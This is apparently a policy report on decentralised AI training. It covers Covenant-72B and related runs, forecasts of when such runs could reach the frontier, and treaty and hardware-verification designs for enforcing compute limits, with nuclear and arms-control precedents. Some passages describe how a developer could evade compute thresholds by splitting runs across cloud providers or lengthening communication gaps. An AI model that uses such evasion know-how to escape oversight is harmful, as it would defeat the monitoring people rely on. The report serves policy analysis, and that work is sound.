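The table lists runs that trained a model from scratch. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so each FLOP figure is 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved contributors, up to 112 H100s at once |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved contributors |
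| Pluralis public run (2025) | 7.5 billion | 36 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | 303 contributors, over 1,700 consumer chips |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70 contributors, about 17 at a time |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48 A100s in five American data centres |

Pluralis's training run for a separate 8-billion-parameter model is also among the largest decentralised runs, and Epoch AI estimates its compute at between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

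Lidin and colleagues compared several of these models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 per cent. INTELLECT-1 scored 33 per cent, nine points below Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained in a data centre using about 40 per cent more compute. An early version of Nous Research's Consilience scored 24 per cent, no better than guessing. Covenant-72B scored 67 per cent, slightly above Llama 2 70B and K2, a centrally trained model that used about 15 per cent more compute than Covenant-72B. The models learned from different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training over the internet, but it rules out a very large loss of performance at this scale.

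Covenant-72B's participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were computing about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for INTELLECT-1. At that pace, the run would have taken about 80 days. About 170 H100s in one room, at 40 per cent utilisation, could have done the same work in the same time. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16, they would have cost a little over $5 million.

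In *ImportAI 449*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) called Covenant-72B impressive but a long way from the frontier. The model was trained on perhaps 160 chips and matched a Meta model from 2023, while developers train frontier models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Clark thought decentralised training could still change who controls AI if it caught up.

The Pluralis run used more than 1,700 consumer chips, although probably not all at once, and was much slower. It did 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP in just over three weeks, or at most about 9 × 10^14 operations a second on average. Two H100s at 40 per cent utilisation do nearly as much. Such a network would have to be about 13,000 times as fast to do 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

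### Claims of larger runs

Several projects in 2026 advertised models with more parameters than Covenant-72B, but a model can be very large and have hardly any training. Orion-100B processed only a thousandth as many tokens as Covenant-72B before its developers stopped training to save money. They wanted to show that their method works on a model of that size, and they did. At the speed Cruz reports, about 9,000 tokens a second, training on 1.1 trillion tokens would take nearly four years. The company 0G promotes DiLoCoX, a 107-billion-parameter rival, but in its own comparison it describes DiLoCoX as a framework and Covenant-72B as a downloadable model.

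Covenant-72B was trained through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in a cryptocurrency called TAO and is divided into projects known as subnets. After the team that built the model left in April 2026, the subnet's new operators announced a trillion-parameter training run for May, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). The model they released in August has 8.6 billion parameters, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a planned successor with 110 billion parameters, which are all still set to random values.

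Teutonic-I came from a contest instead of a joint training run. Over 70 days, competitors downloaded the current best model, trained it further on their own hardware and submitted the result. A submission replaced the current best if it predicted text measurably better, which happened 203 times. Teutonic-I scored 75 per cent on MMLU, eight points more than Covenant-72B, although it is about an eighth of the size. Slow connections hardly mattered because competitors did not have to link their machines for training. But the operators do not name the training data or report any check for leaked test questions, so part of that score may come from training on similar questions. Each competitor's hardware also had to handle training the whole model, which makes the method harder to use for very large models.

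The largest open project of 2026 did not train over the internet. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) describes a model that trains on chips a foundation paid for. It uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token and trains on 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

### When internet training might catch up

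In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier runs. Decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier runs were growing about fivefold. The gap was therefore shrinking by a factor of four each year, and at those rates it would close after

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5 years.

That would be around the end of 2030. Epoch AI itself estimates five and a half years, but does not expect the growth to last long enough for decentralised runs to catch up this decade.

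The growth has probably slowed already. Twentyfold growth from Consilience would have led to a run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2026. Covenant-72B, the largest decentralised run whose size can be calculated, used less than a tenth of that.

Epoch AI's main doubt is whether a network could gather enough chips. It compares such a network with Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, Folding@home could do about 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second. Over 100 days, that would total 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what developers used to train GPT-4 and other leading models of its generation. This comparison is optimistic. Kryś and colleagues attribute about 94 per cent of that speed to 280,000 graphics processors, but warn that the figure does not carry over directly to AI training, which is a very different kind of work.

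Epoch AI also makes a comparison with Bitcoin, whose miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. That would pay for an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, roughly the size of Amazon's in New Carlisle, which could do a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin looks much larger when measured by electricity. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) estimates that it used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, and concludes that a single network had already assembled far more computing capacity than any company. But equipment cost is the better guide, because Bitcoin machines cannot train AI and a training network would have to buy or attract different hardware.

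Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that decentralised runs could grow between 50-fold and 5,000-fold. It thinks rapid growth could continue for three to six years, but at twentyfold a year even a 5,000-fold increase would take only 2.8 years. Frontier runs growing fivefold a year would by then be nearly 100 times larger than they are now, and still about 20 times larger than decentralised runs. A decentralised network could catch up only if it became much larger than Bitcoin's or if the leading companies slowed down.

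During a halt, decentralised networks would have a fixed target, as a hidden cluster would. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B did. If better methods cut the compute needed sixfold each year, a network no larger than Covenant-72B's could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in about three years. If they cut it threefold each year, it would take nearly five. A network with the training capacity implied by Folding@home's peak speed would need less than a year and a half at either rate. Epoch AI's forecast that decentralised training will not reach the frontier is therefore less reassuring for a halt than for a slowdown.

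### Detection and shutdown

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, which OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, from fully decentralised networks, which would be much harder to shut down. Members of a decentralised network would find each other, check each other's work and carry on if some dropped out, so switching off one machine would achieve very little. If the network also ran the finished model on members' machines, there would be no data centre to close.

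A single developer could also use these methods to hide a large run by dividing it among several cloud companies, each of which would see only an ordinary customer. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. Cloud companies might notice it if they shared information about how much data their customers exchange and with whom. But the traffic is intermittent. INTELLECT-1's machines trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges, and a developer could lengthen the gaps to make the pattern harder to recognise. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argues that if cloud companies have to identify only customers who use more than a certain amount of compute, evaders would know exactly how small to make each piece.

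Nobody had built a fully decentralised training network when Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025. Covenant-72B came closer than earlier runs by letting anyone join without approval, but it still depended on several services that a government could identify.

### What a government could still control

**Chip purchases.** Low-communication methods change where the chips can be but do not reduce the number needed, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to stay useful. Covenant-72B's contributors used data-centre chips, and Orion-100B's developers rented theirs from cloud companies. A government could trace these chips through sellers and cloud companies, without monitoring home internet connections. The compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz made a similar argument in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, estimating that only about a dozen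 companies own enough compute for a frontier model, even counting all of a company's sites together. Consumer graphics cards are much harder to trace because ordinary people already own so many.

**Coordinators.** In Covenant-72B's training, a program called a validator tested whether each contribution improved the model and chose up to 20 to include in each round. The contributors exchanged their updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American internet company. A court could order Cloudflare to close those accounts, which would interrupt training until the contributors found another service. Pluralis's system includes an "Authorizer" that decides which machines may take part. A group could move these services abroad or replace them with software its members run jointly, but that would take more engineering and might slow training.

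**Payments.** Bittensor's contributors rent or buy expensive hardware because they expect to earn TAO. If exchanges could not legally trade TAO, many contributors would lose their reason to take part, although governments have had mixed success in suppressing Bitcoin mining. Control over the payments can also be more centralised than it looks. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reported that Sam Dare's company Covenant AI, which built Covenant-72B, left Bittensor in April 2026 over the influence of Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves. Dare accused Steeves of suspending payments to the company's subnets. Steeves denied that he could do this, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. If Dare is right, a government could stop a subnet's payments by pressuring one person.

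**Published software** is the weakest point of control. After Covenant AI left, other contributors restarted its three subnets from the published code, according to BlockEden.xyz. The network could therefore have continued even if a government had closed the company. A government could ban people from publishing new training methods, but that would mean monitoring researchers (level 4), and it could not recall code that people have already copied.

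Today's largest training runs over the internet could therefore be controlled mostly at levels 1 to 3, through chip makers, data centres and the owners of small clusters. But if the Pluralis approach succeeded, the participants would be people with gaming computers, and finding them would take level 5 monitoring.

### The builders' hopes and the sceptics' case

The people building these networks want them to be hard for any single owner to control. Long, who works at Pluralis, wants an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" competitor to the large AI companies. He argues that a network could eventually assemble more computing power than any company and so train the best models, even if each operation cost more. Useful small models would attract contributors along the way. Kryś and colleagues also see possible benefits, such as preventing a few companies from gaining too much power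 and letting people contribute private data to training without handing it over.

Cruz makes an economic case for training over the internet. Orion-100B trained about 65 per cent as fast as it would have on the same kind of chips side by side. Renting 16 A100s, enough for one copy of the model, cost about $20 an hour, compared with $50 for eight B200s. The A100s make it cheaper to join a training run, but they don't make the training itself cheaper, because by Nvidia's published speeds the eight B200s can do about 3.6 times as many operations a second for 2.5 times the price. Cruz expects larger savings from old or idle chips that their owners would rent out for very little.

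Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, told Transformer that training a frontier model on ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Covenant-72B has since weakened the argument about speed, at least for contributors with data-centre chips, but the Pluralis run suggests that Erdil was largely right about home computers. Heim and Pilz added that sites large enough for frontier training would be hard to hide, as would the cables between them. Low-communication methods reduce the need for special cables, which weakens their point about cables. Transformer also warned that reinforcement learning might make decentralised training easier, and Erdil said researchers did not yet understand it well.

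Large companies can use every improvement that the networks make. In April, Google DeepMind (2026) described a new version of DiLoCo that works at internet speeds and can combine older and newer chips in one run without making the model worse. A company with millions of chips gains more from this than a network with a few hundred, which is one reason Kryś and colleagues expect the large companies to keep their lead.

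Hyperdimensional warns that strict rules would work like the war on drugs and push AI development underground, where governments would have even less control over it. How far that happened would depend on what people could achieve while evading the rules. At present, someone who wanted to train a forbidden model would gain little from recruiting strangers on the internet, who might reveal or sabotage the work. The largest training run over the internet so far did no more than 170 H100s could do in a single room, which would be easier to keep secret than a public network.

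## Design studies of what enforcement would inspect

The strictest detailed proposal for limiting AI is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP, and require clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in monitored facilities. Keeping 17 H100s in one building would therefore be illegal unless inspectors had access to them. Other researchers have designed regimes that would monitor fewer people, mostly because they aim to slow AI companies or enforce particular rules, which is easier than stopping superintelligence everywhere.

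### Inspectors, registers and searches

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which other countries could join later. A technical body would do the daily work, and either government could veto its decisions.

A developer planning a training run between the two thresholds would have to show the technical body all the code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the developer used only methods from an approved list, but could not take data away. The technical body could stop the run if the model showed worrying abilities. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, because governments cannot recall open-weight models already downloaded. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission, and the technical body could exempt uses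 it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would have to find every cluster in its territory that exceeds the limit and register the cluster's location, chip types and serial numbers. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. After that, governments would have to give 14 days' notice of any transfer of chips and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body certified its destruction.

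To find the chips, governments would combine compulsory reporting with sellers' records, electricity data, intelligence work, whistleblowers' tips and police investigations. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters below 100 could be quite difficult to find. The legal limit of 16 is far below what governments could reliably detect from outside. Scher and colleagues chose it partly because very few individuals own that many chips, and partly because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation. For clusters of a few dozen chips, enforcement would depend on paperwork and informants. Policing these clusters would require monitoring level 3, and inspectors would have the least assurance about them.

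Inspectors would have permanent access to registered sites, with tamper-proof cameras and meters. If they had no adequate way to tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The treaty also provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. The Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory, although a refusal would arouse suspicion. Both countries would also keep using their own intelligence services to check on each other.

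These rules set fixed limits on the inspectors, which an authoritarian regime lacks. However, only governments can use the treaty's dispute procedure, so a company that lost the use of its chips would have to go to its own country's courts. In some countries, those courts would not rule against the government.

### Why the draft also bans research

Scher and colleagues give two reasons, besides the steady fall in the compute needed for a given ability, why limits on chips would fail without restrictions on research. First, progress can come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and a similar jump during a halt might give inspectors little warning. Second, somebody might develop a kind of AI that needs far less compute than today's models, and chip inspections would miss it.

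The restrictions would cover research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, decentralised training methods that could escape monitoring, and better AI chips and ways of making them. Officials would classify this work as either controlled or prohibited, and researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring. Member countries could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

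How many people this affects depends on how broadly officials apply it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that the people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, roughly a million work for the main hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Their working figure of thousands to tens of thousands is therefore reasonable for today's frontier research, but would be too low if the ban had to cover new kinds of AI that an outsider could develop on ordinary hardware.

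Aaron Scher, one of the draft's lead authors, later catalogued 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). The mildest include protected channels for whistleblowers and signed statements from employees that their company is doing no forbidden work. Under stricter measures, similar to those at nuclear weapons laboratories, high-risk researchers might have to register their plans in advance, submit papers for review before publication, use computers with monitoring software and work in secure rooms without personal phones. For suspected secret projects, Scher lists search warrants, sting operations, lie detection, and interviews with researchers and people close to them.

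Some of these tools would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that 20 of 20,000 researchers are breaking the ban, and that a lie detector catches 80 per cent of offenders but wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 16 offenders and 1,998 innocent researchers, so fewer than one suspect in a hundred would be guilty. These accuracy figures are invented, but Scher acknowledges that scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening. He suggests that weak signals could still prompt further investigation, which in this example would mean investigating about a tenth of all researchers.

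The research ban is the hardest part of the treaty to reconcile with a free society, because it restricts what people may write and teach. Scher and colleagues compare it with the American rule that information about nuclear weapon design is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. They note that the rule's constitutionality remains unresolved. A nuclear weapon is also easier to define than research that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence. Officials would have to predict where research will lead, which Scher admits is hard. The technical body's director-general could also widen the definition for 30 days before the Executive Council had to approve the change. Researchers could ask for a ruling on what was legal, but might reasonably avoid a whole subject instead.

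Supporters of the ban can reply that it would work mostly through ordinary respect for the law, with little need for searches. Scher guesses that criminalising frontier research would cut the effort put into it to 1 to 10 per cent of its former level. If 20,000 people were doing such work before the ban, the remaining effort would be equivalent to that of 200 to 2,000 people. Those still working would have no legal access to large clusters, but about half of the published improvements that Peter Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size.

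He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI can do the research itself. An illegal project would then need chips but very few people, so interviews and whistleblowers would become less useful. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections than monitoring human researchers, but inspectors would first have to find the computers those systems ran on.

### Lighter designs and an international monopoly

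The least intrusive of the detailed designs would begin with a few AI companies. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, propose that each company log everything its chips do. The company would then sort the entries into research that makes AI more capable and everything else, such as serving customers or studying safety. The version on Larsen and Dean's own site suggests publishing the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that aren't capabilities research. An independent auditor would check the figures.

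In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company spends 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities research. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own progress, by a year. They think this delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to prepare something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty. Their proposal could therefore be a first step towards the strictest design as well as an alternative to it.

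Dean and Larsen expect that companies under pressure will cheat, for instance by using outside compute or mislabelling research. They argue that further checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If this means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, the error for a company with 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, would be 72,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than twice the number needed for a 10^26 FLOP training run lasting 100 days. An error of this size might be tolerable in an agreement to slow down, but it would be far too large for a ban at 10^24 FLOP.

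*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would rely more on controlling hardware than on auditing its owners. Governments would register chips, check who buys them and limit production and exports. Chips would also have built-in limits, such as offline licensing, which would stop a chip from working unless its owner regularly renewed a licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to employers withholding tax from wages, because it prevents violations instead of punishing them later. They acknowledge that not all of the mechanisms are ready.

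A pause button would require fewer visits from inspectors, but it would give enormous power to whoever issued the licences. A government could use the same system to shut down a newspaper's AI service or a rival country's hospitals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore urges caution about verification systems that can also enforce rules, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

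Baker and colleagues studied how governments could verify rules on AI without seeing one another's secrets. They describe six separate layers of checks, so that a failure in one need not ruin the whole system:

1. security features in the chips themselves;
2. devices that record data passing between chips;
3. sensors that measure such things as power use;
4. whistleblower programmes;
5. interviews with staff;
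6. national intelligence work.

The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a loyal team. The three technical layers could be circumvented until engineers made substantial progress.

Baker and colleagues deliberately consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months. This spares universities and most firms from inspection but leaves a lot of compute unmonitored. At 40 per cent utilisation, 2,000 H100s running for 90 days could do about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. A regime can exempt small clusters only if the models they can train are safe enough to go unmonitored.

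*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) considers giving one international organisation control of the most advanced AI as another way to reduce monitoring. Many scholars and policymakers proposed something similar for nuclear technology in the 1940s. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that such a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than limits on many national programmes, but might erode national sovereignty. A likely reason monitoring would be less invasive is that inspectors would only have to notice a rival project, not examine every permitted project for hidden violations.

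A monopoly would also concentrate power more than any other design here. Its staff would control the most capable AI in the world, and other countries would have few ways to restrain them if they misused it. The lighter monitoring might not last either, because the monopoly would have to look for rivals in smaller and smaller clusters as training came to need less hardware. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to say whether a monopoly, verified limits or an agreement against proliferation is most feasible. They find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

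| Design | Whom it would watch | Powers needed | Main safeguards | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Chip makers, owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents, AI researchers | Permanent access to data centres, approval of training runs, short-notice inspections, research bans | Capped number of challenge inspections, confidentiality rules, whistleblower protection | 1–4 |
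| Baker and colleagues' six layers | Operators of thousands of chips, and their staff | Monitoring devices, interviews, intelligence work | Confidential analysis, no monitoring of small-scale computing, joint approval of enforcement | 1–2, partly 4 |
| Compute Pause Button | Chip makers, sellers and buyers | Chip registers, production and export limits, licences that can disable chips | Compute thresholds, independent audits | 1–2, partly 3 |
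| Larsen and Dean's disclosures | Leading AI companies | Audits of company logs | Outside auditor, published error estimates | 2 |
| International monopoly | Possible rivals to one organisation | Authority to forbid frontier AI elsewhere | International control in place of control by one country | 1–2 |

The levels describe what each design would cover at first. None includes home computers or general internet traffic, and only Scher and colleagues' treaty would ban a broad class of research.

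### Whether a chip can prove what it is not doing

Inspectors need to know whether a data centre is doing forbidden training, but its customers may be using it for medical records, military planning or trade secrets. Much of the disagreement about privacy is therefore over whether the owner can prove, without showing anyone the customers' work, that no forbidden training took place.

*Governing Through the Cloud*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that cloud companies can use non-confidential information they mostly already have to work out whether a customer is doing large-scale training or inference. This works if the customer is honest, but a government trying to hide a project could falsify the information, so a treaty needs stronger evidence.

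One approach is compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes secure processors that would issue a receipt for each job a chip did. The receipts would show that no job was part of a forbidden run, and that the jobs added up to the data centre's full capacity. Inspectors would see the totals but not the customers' data.

The accounts would have to be very accurate to enforce a low threshold. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 690,000 chip-hours, or nearly 10 per cent of the total, so its absence from the receipts would be obvious. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 7,000 chip-hours, or about 0.1 per cent. Ordinary breakdowns and idle time could easily explain a gap of that size unless the owner could document them precisely.

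Inspectors would also need to know that the receipts were true. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests repeating part of a declared job in a separate data centre that both sides trust. If the owner says a program turned one version of a model into the next, the trusted machines can run the same program and compare the results. Both sides would have to guard those machines because the machines would hold some of the owner's code and data.

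Another suggestion in the same study is to divide a data centre into small groups of chips with only slow connections between them. The chips could still answer customers' questions, but they could not exchange updates fast enough for ordinary large-scale training. This would help privacy because inspectors would examine cables instead of data. However, the developers of Covenant-72B cut training traffic about 4,400-fold, so a speed limit that would stop ordinary training might not stop theirs. This helps explain why Scher and colleagues want to ban research into such methods.

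Enforcement could also rely on evidence from the chips themselves. Some already have a feature called confidential computing, which seals a program off from the machine's owner and can produce a signed statement of which program ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that using this feature to enforce rules on AI still requires research and development. The main limitation is scale, because the versions studied could not handle jobs that use several processors together, and frontier training uses thousands.

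Even if a chip could handle such jobs, both governments would have to trust it. China might suspect that an American company had built a backdoor into the chip, and the United States might suspect that China had altered it after delivery. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* identifies the difficulty of auditing the hardware as the biggest problem. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, explores a way to avoid this problem by having auditors check the data that enters and leaves a cluster for signs of undeclared work.

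Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the chip. They show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer could in principle prove that a training run stayed below a threshold while keeping the model secret. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that no technical method for verifying training exists today, so current rules depend on companies' own reports. They also dispute recent studies' judgment that zero-knowledge proofs, though promising, are impractical for frontier models.

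A lower standard of proof might be enough to deter cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a government trying to cheat in secret has to worry about being caught. Cheating does not pay if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.

If inspectors have a 25 per cent chance of catching a violation, for example, the penalty must be more than four times as large as the gain to deter it. This reasoning works well for ordinary violations with limited gains, but it is less convincing for superintelligence, because a government that expected a decisive advantage might also expect to escape punishment.

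*Draconian measures*, by an export-control adviser, found no private way to block only the excessively risky uses of AI chips. The adviser believes that computing has no meaningful precedent for one. Most of the methods described here have the easier goal of showing that a large data centre did not carry out a large undeclared training run. Even if they succeed, they might not be able to tell a dangerous request from a harmless one.

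In 2026, nobody had a finished system that could achieve even the easier goal across a frontier data centre. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that ideal on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop, and say they know of no significant progress since the estimate was published in 2024. They hope engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years if governments were already tracking the chips. A treaty signed before such controls were ready would have to rely on inspectors inside data centres or on switching chips off. Switching chips off would fully protect users' privacy but end the service they were using.

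### When inspectors need to see the questions

Proving that a data centre did no training would not rule out forbidden research there. An existing model could design new algorithms through inference alone, on chips that might also be serving ordinary users. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence development in this way. That is much harder to assume given METR's findings about how much AI now speeds up Anthropic's research.

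Scher's 2026 catalogue includes software that would scan everything people ask AI models, and all the models' answers and tool use, for forbidden research. AI companies already scan some of this material for other dangerous uses, such as help with biological weapons. Under a treaty, they would also have to prove to foreign inspectors that they were scanning all of it. Most customers would never meet an inspector, but a government that controlled the software could change what it searched for. This scanning is closer to level 6 than to level 2 in the number of people it affects.

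Enforcers could avoid reading people's questions by letting chips run only approved models that are unable to do forbidden research. Nobody can yet reliably show that a model is unable to do such research, and chips would also need a secure way to identify the model they were running. Scher notes that the closest precedent, media companies' copy-protection technology, has a poor record. The longer AI improves before a treaty begins, the more enforcers would have to choose between inspecting users' conversations and withdrawing useful models.

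### Location checks and the burden on the public

Checking where a chip is reveals much less about its owner than checking what the chip does. In one proposed system, a computer at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a hundredth of a second proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several computers could narrow the area. Inspectors could then notice if a registered chip moved to another country or stopped replying, without learning anything about its user's work.

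In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) of MIRI estimates that training spread over small sites could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold, though it would cost more than training in one place. Rahman then rates countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and states, and by how much they would burden everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on others |
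|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower schemes | High | Low | Very low |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Memory limit on unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Capping internet speeds | High | Low | Extreme |

Rahman recommends the first four. Only the last two would reach level 5, and they compare badly with the rest. Encryption hides the content of most internet traffic, so monitoring it would intrude on the public and find very little. Capping speeds could hinder private groups, but only if governments slowed household connections far below what people use now. Such measures would be oppressive, as critics say, but on these ratings a government that wanted effective enforcement would have little reason to adopt them. It would also have few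 alternatives if the milder measures failed.

None of the six rates higher than medium against a state. Watching citizens more closely would not solve this, since a government running a secret project would control the police and could threaten its own whistleblowers. Foreign intelligence services and inspectors would have to find the project.

The ratings are Rahman's judgement alone, and others might weigh the burdens differently. A register of who owns powerful chips places little burden on the public while officials use it as intended, but the ratings do not measure what a hostile government could do with it. The location checks do not exist on current hardware, and Rahman says engineers cannot add them to chips that lack suitable built-in software. Until chips with such checks replaced today's chips, a register would depend on owners' declarations, sellers' records and visits.

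Rahman's work has already changed the draft treaty. The original limit for unregistered clusters counted only computing speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced that the limit would also count memory. A cluster now needs registration if it exceeds either the speed of 16 H100s or their combined 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. MIRI estimated that this would nearly double the cost of evading the treaty and require five times as many sites, giving inspectors and whistleblowers more chances to find one. Rahman's later paper estimates the increase in cost at about 50 per cent for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP.

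According to Rahman, ordinary research workstations and standard eight-chip servers would still fall below the limit. But newer chips tend to have more memory, so fewer of them will add up to 1,280 gigabytes. If the limit stays the same, more small laboratories and firms will have to register as they replace their equipment, even if they own no more chips than before.

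## Case evidence from earlier controls on technology

No government has tried any of these designs for AI, but governments have spent decades trying to control bombs, nerve agents and software, and have tried to control AI chips since 2022. This section compares those attempts by what the authorities watched, whether they watched ordinary people, how much got past them, and whether their powers later spread beyond the original purpose.

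### Nuclear material and North Korea's bomb

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audits nuclear material. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons declare their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors compare the records with the actual stock, using seals, cameras and laboratory samples. They aim to notice quickly if 8 kilograms of plutonium go missing, which is about enough for a bomb. The agency makes roughly 3,000 visits a year to about 1,300 sites. Its inspections do not involve the general public, because private individuals do not own plutonium.

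In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Five of those had tested a bomb before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Alliances and expense also discouraged other countries, so inspections were not the only reason the number stayed low.

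North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and first let inspectors check its declared material in 1992. It said it had separated plutonium only once, about 90 grams, but the inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times. In 1993 it refused to show them two waste sites that might have shown which was true. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production in 1994. When the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and it then left the treaty and tested a bomb in October 2006. Inspectors had found the discrepancy fourteen years before the test, but other governments could not agree on anything that would stop the programme. Closer surveillance of North Korean citizens would not have helped, because the government building the bomb already watched them more strictly than almost any other government watches its people.

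After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency learned that Iraq had run a secret uranium enrichment programme, partly at a site they visited regularly. In 1997, the agency drew up an Additional Protocol that expanded its powers. Countries that accept it must also report the manufacture of centrifuge parts and some nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, some of them at two hours' notice. The protocol extended inspection from materials towards research, but only within the nuclear field and only in countries that agreed to it.

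### Missiles and chemical plants

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia in force from 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's missile, submarine and bomber bases. The warheads stayed under covers that hid their design while inspectors counted them, and inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that an object declared non-nuclear was non-nuclear. The two countries carried out 328 inspections. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, since Russia refused to restart them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026.

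The inspectors observed no civilians, and their powers never widened. Little seems to have leaked either. The US State Department thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but it could not be sure without inspections. An AI agreement between two rivals could also end with one of them walking out.

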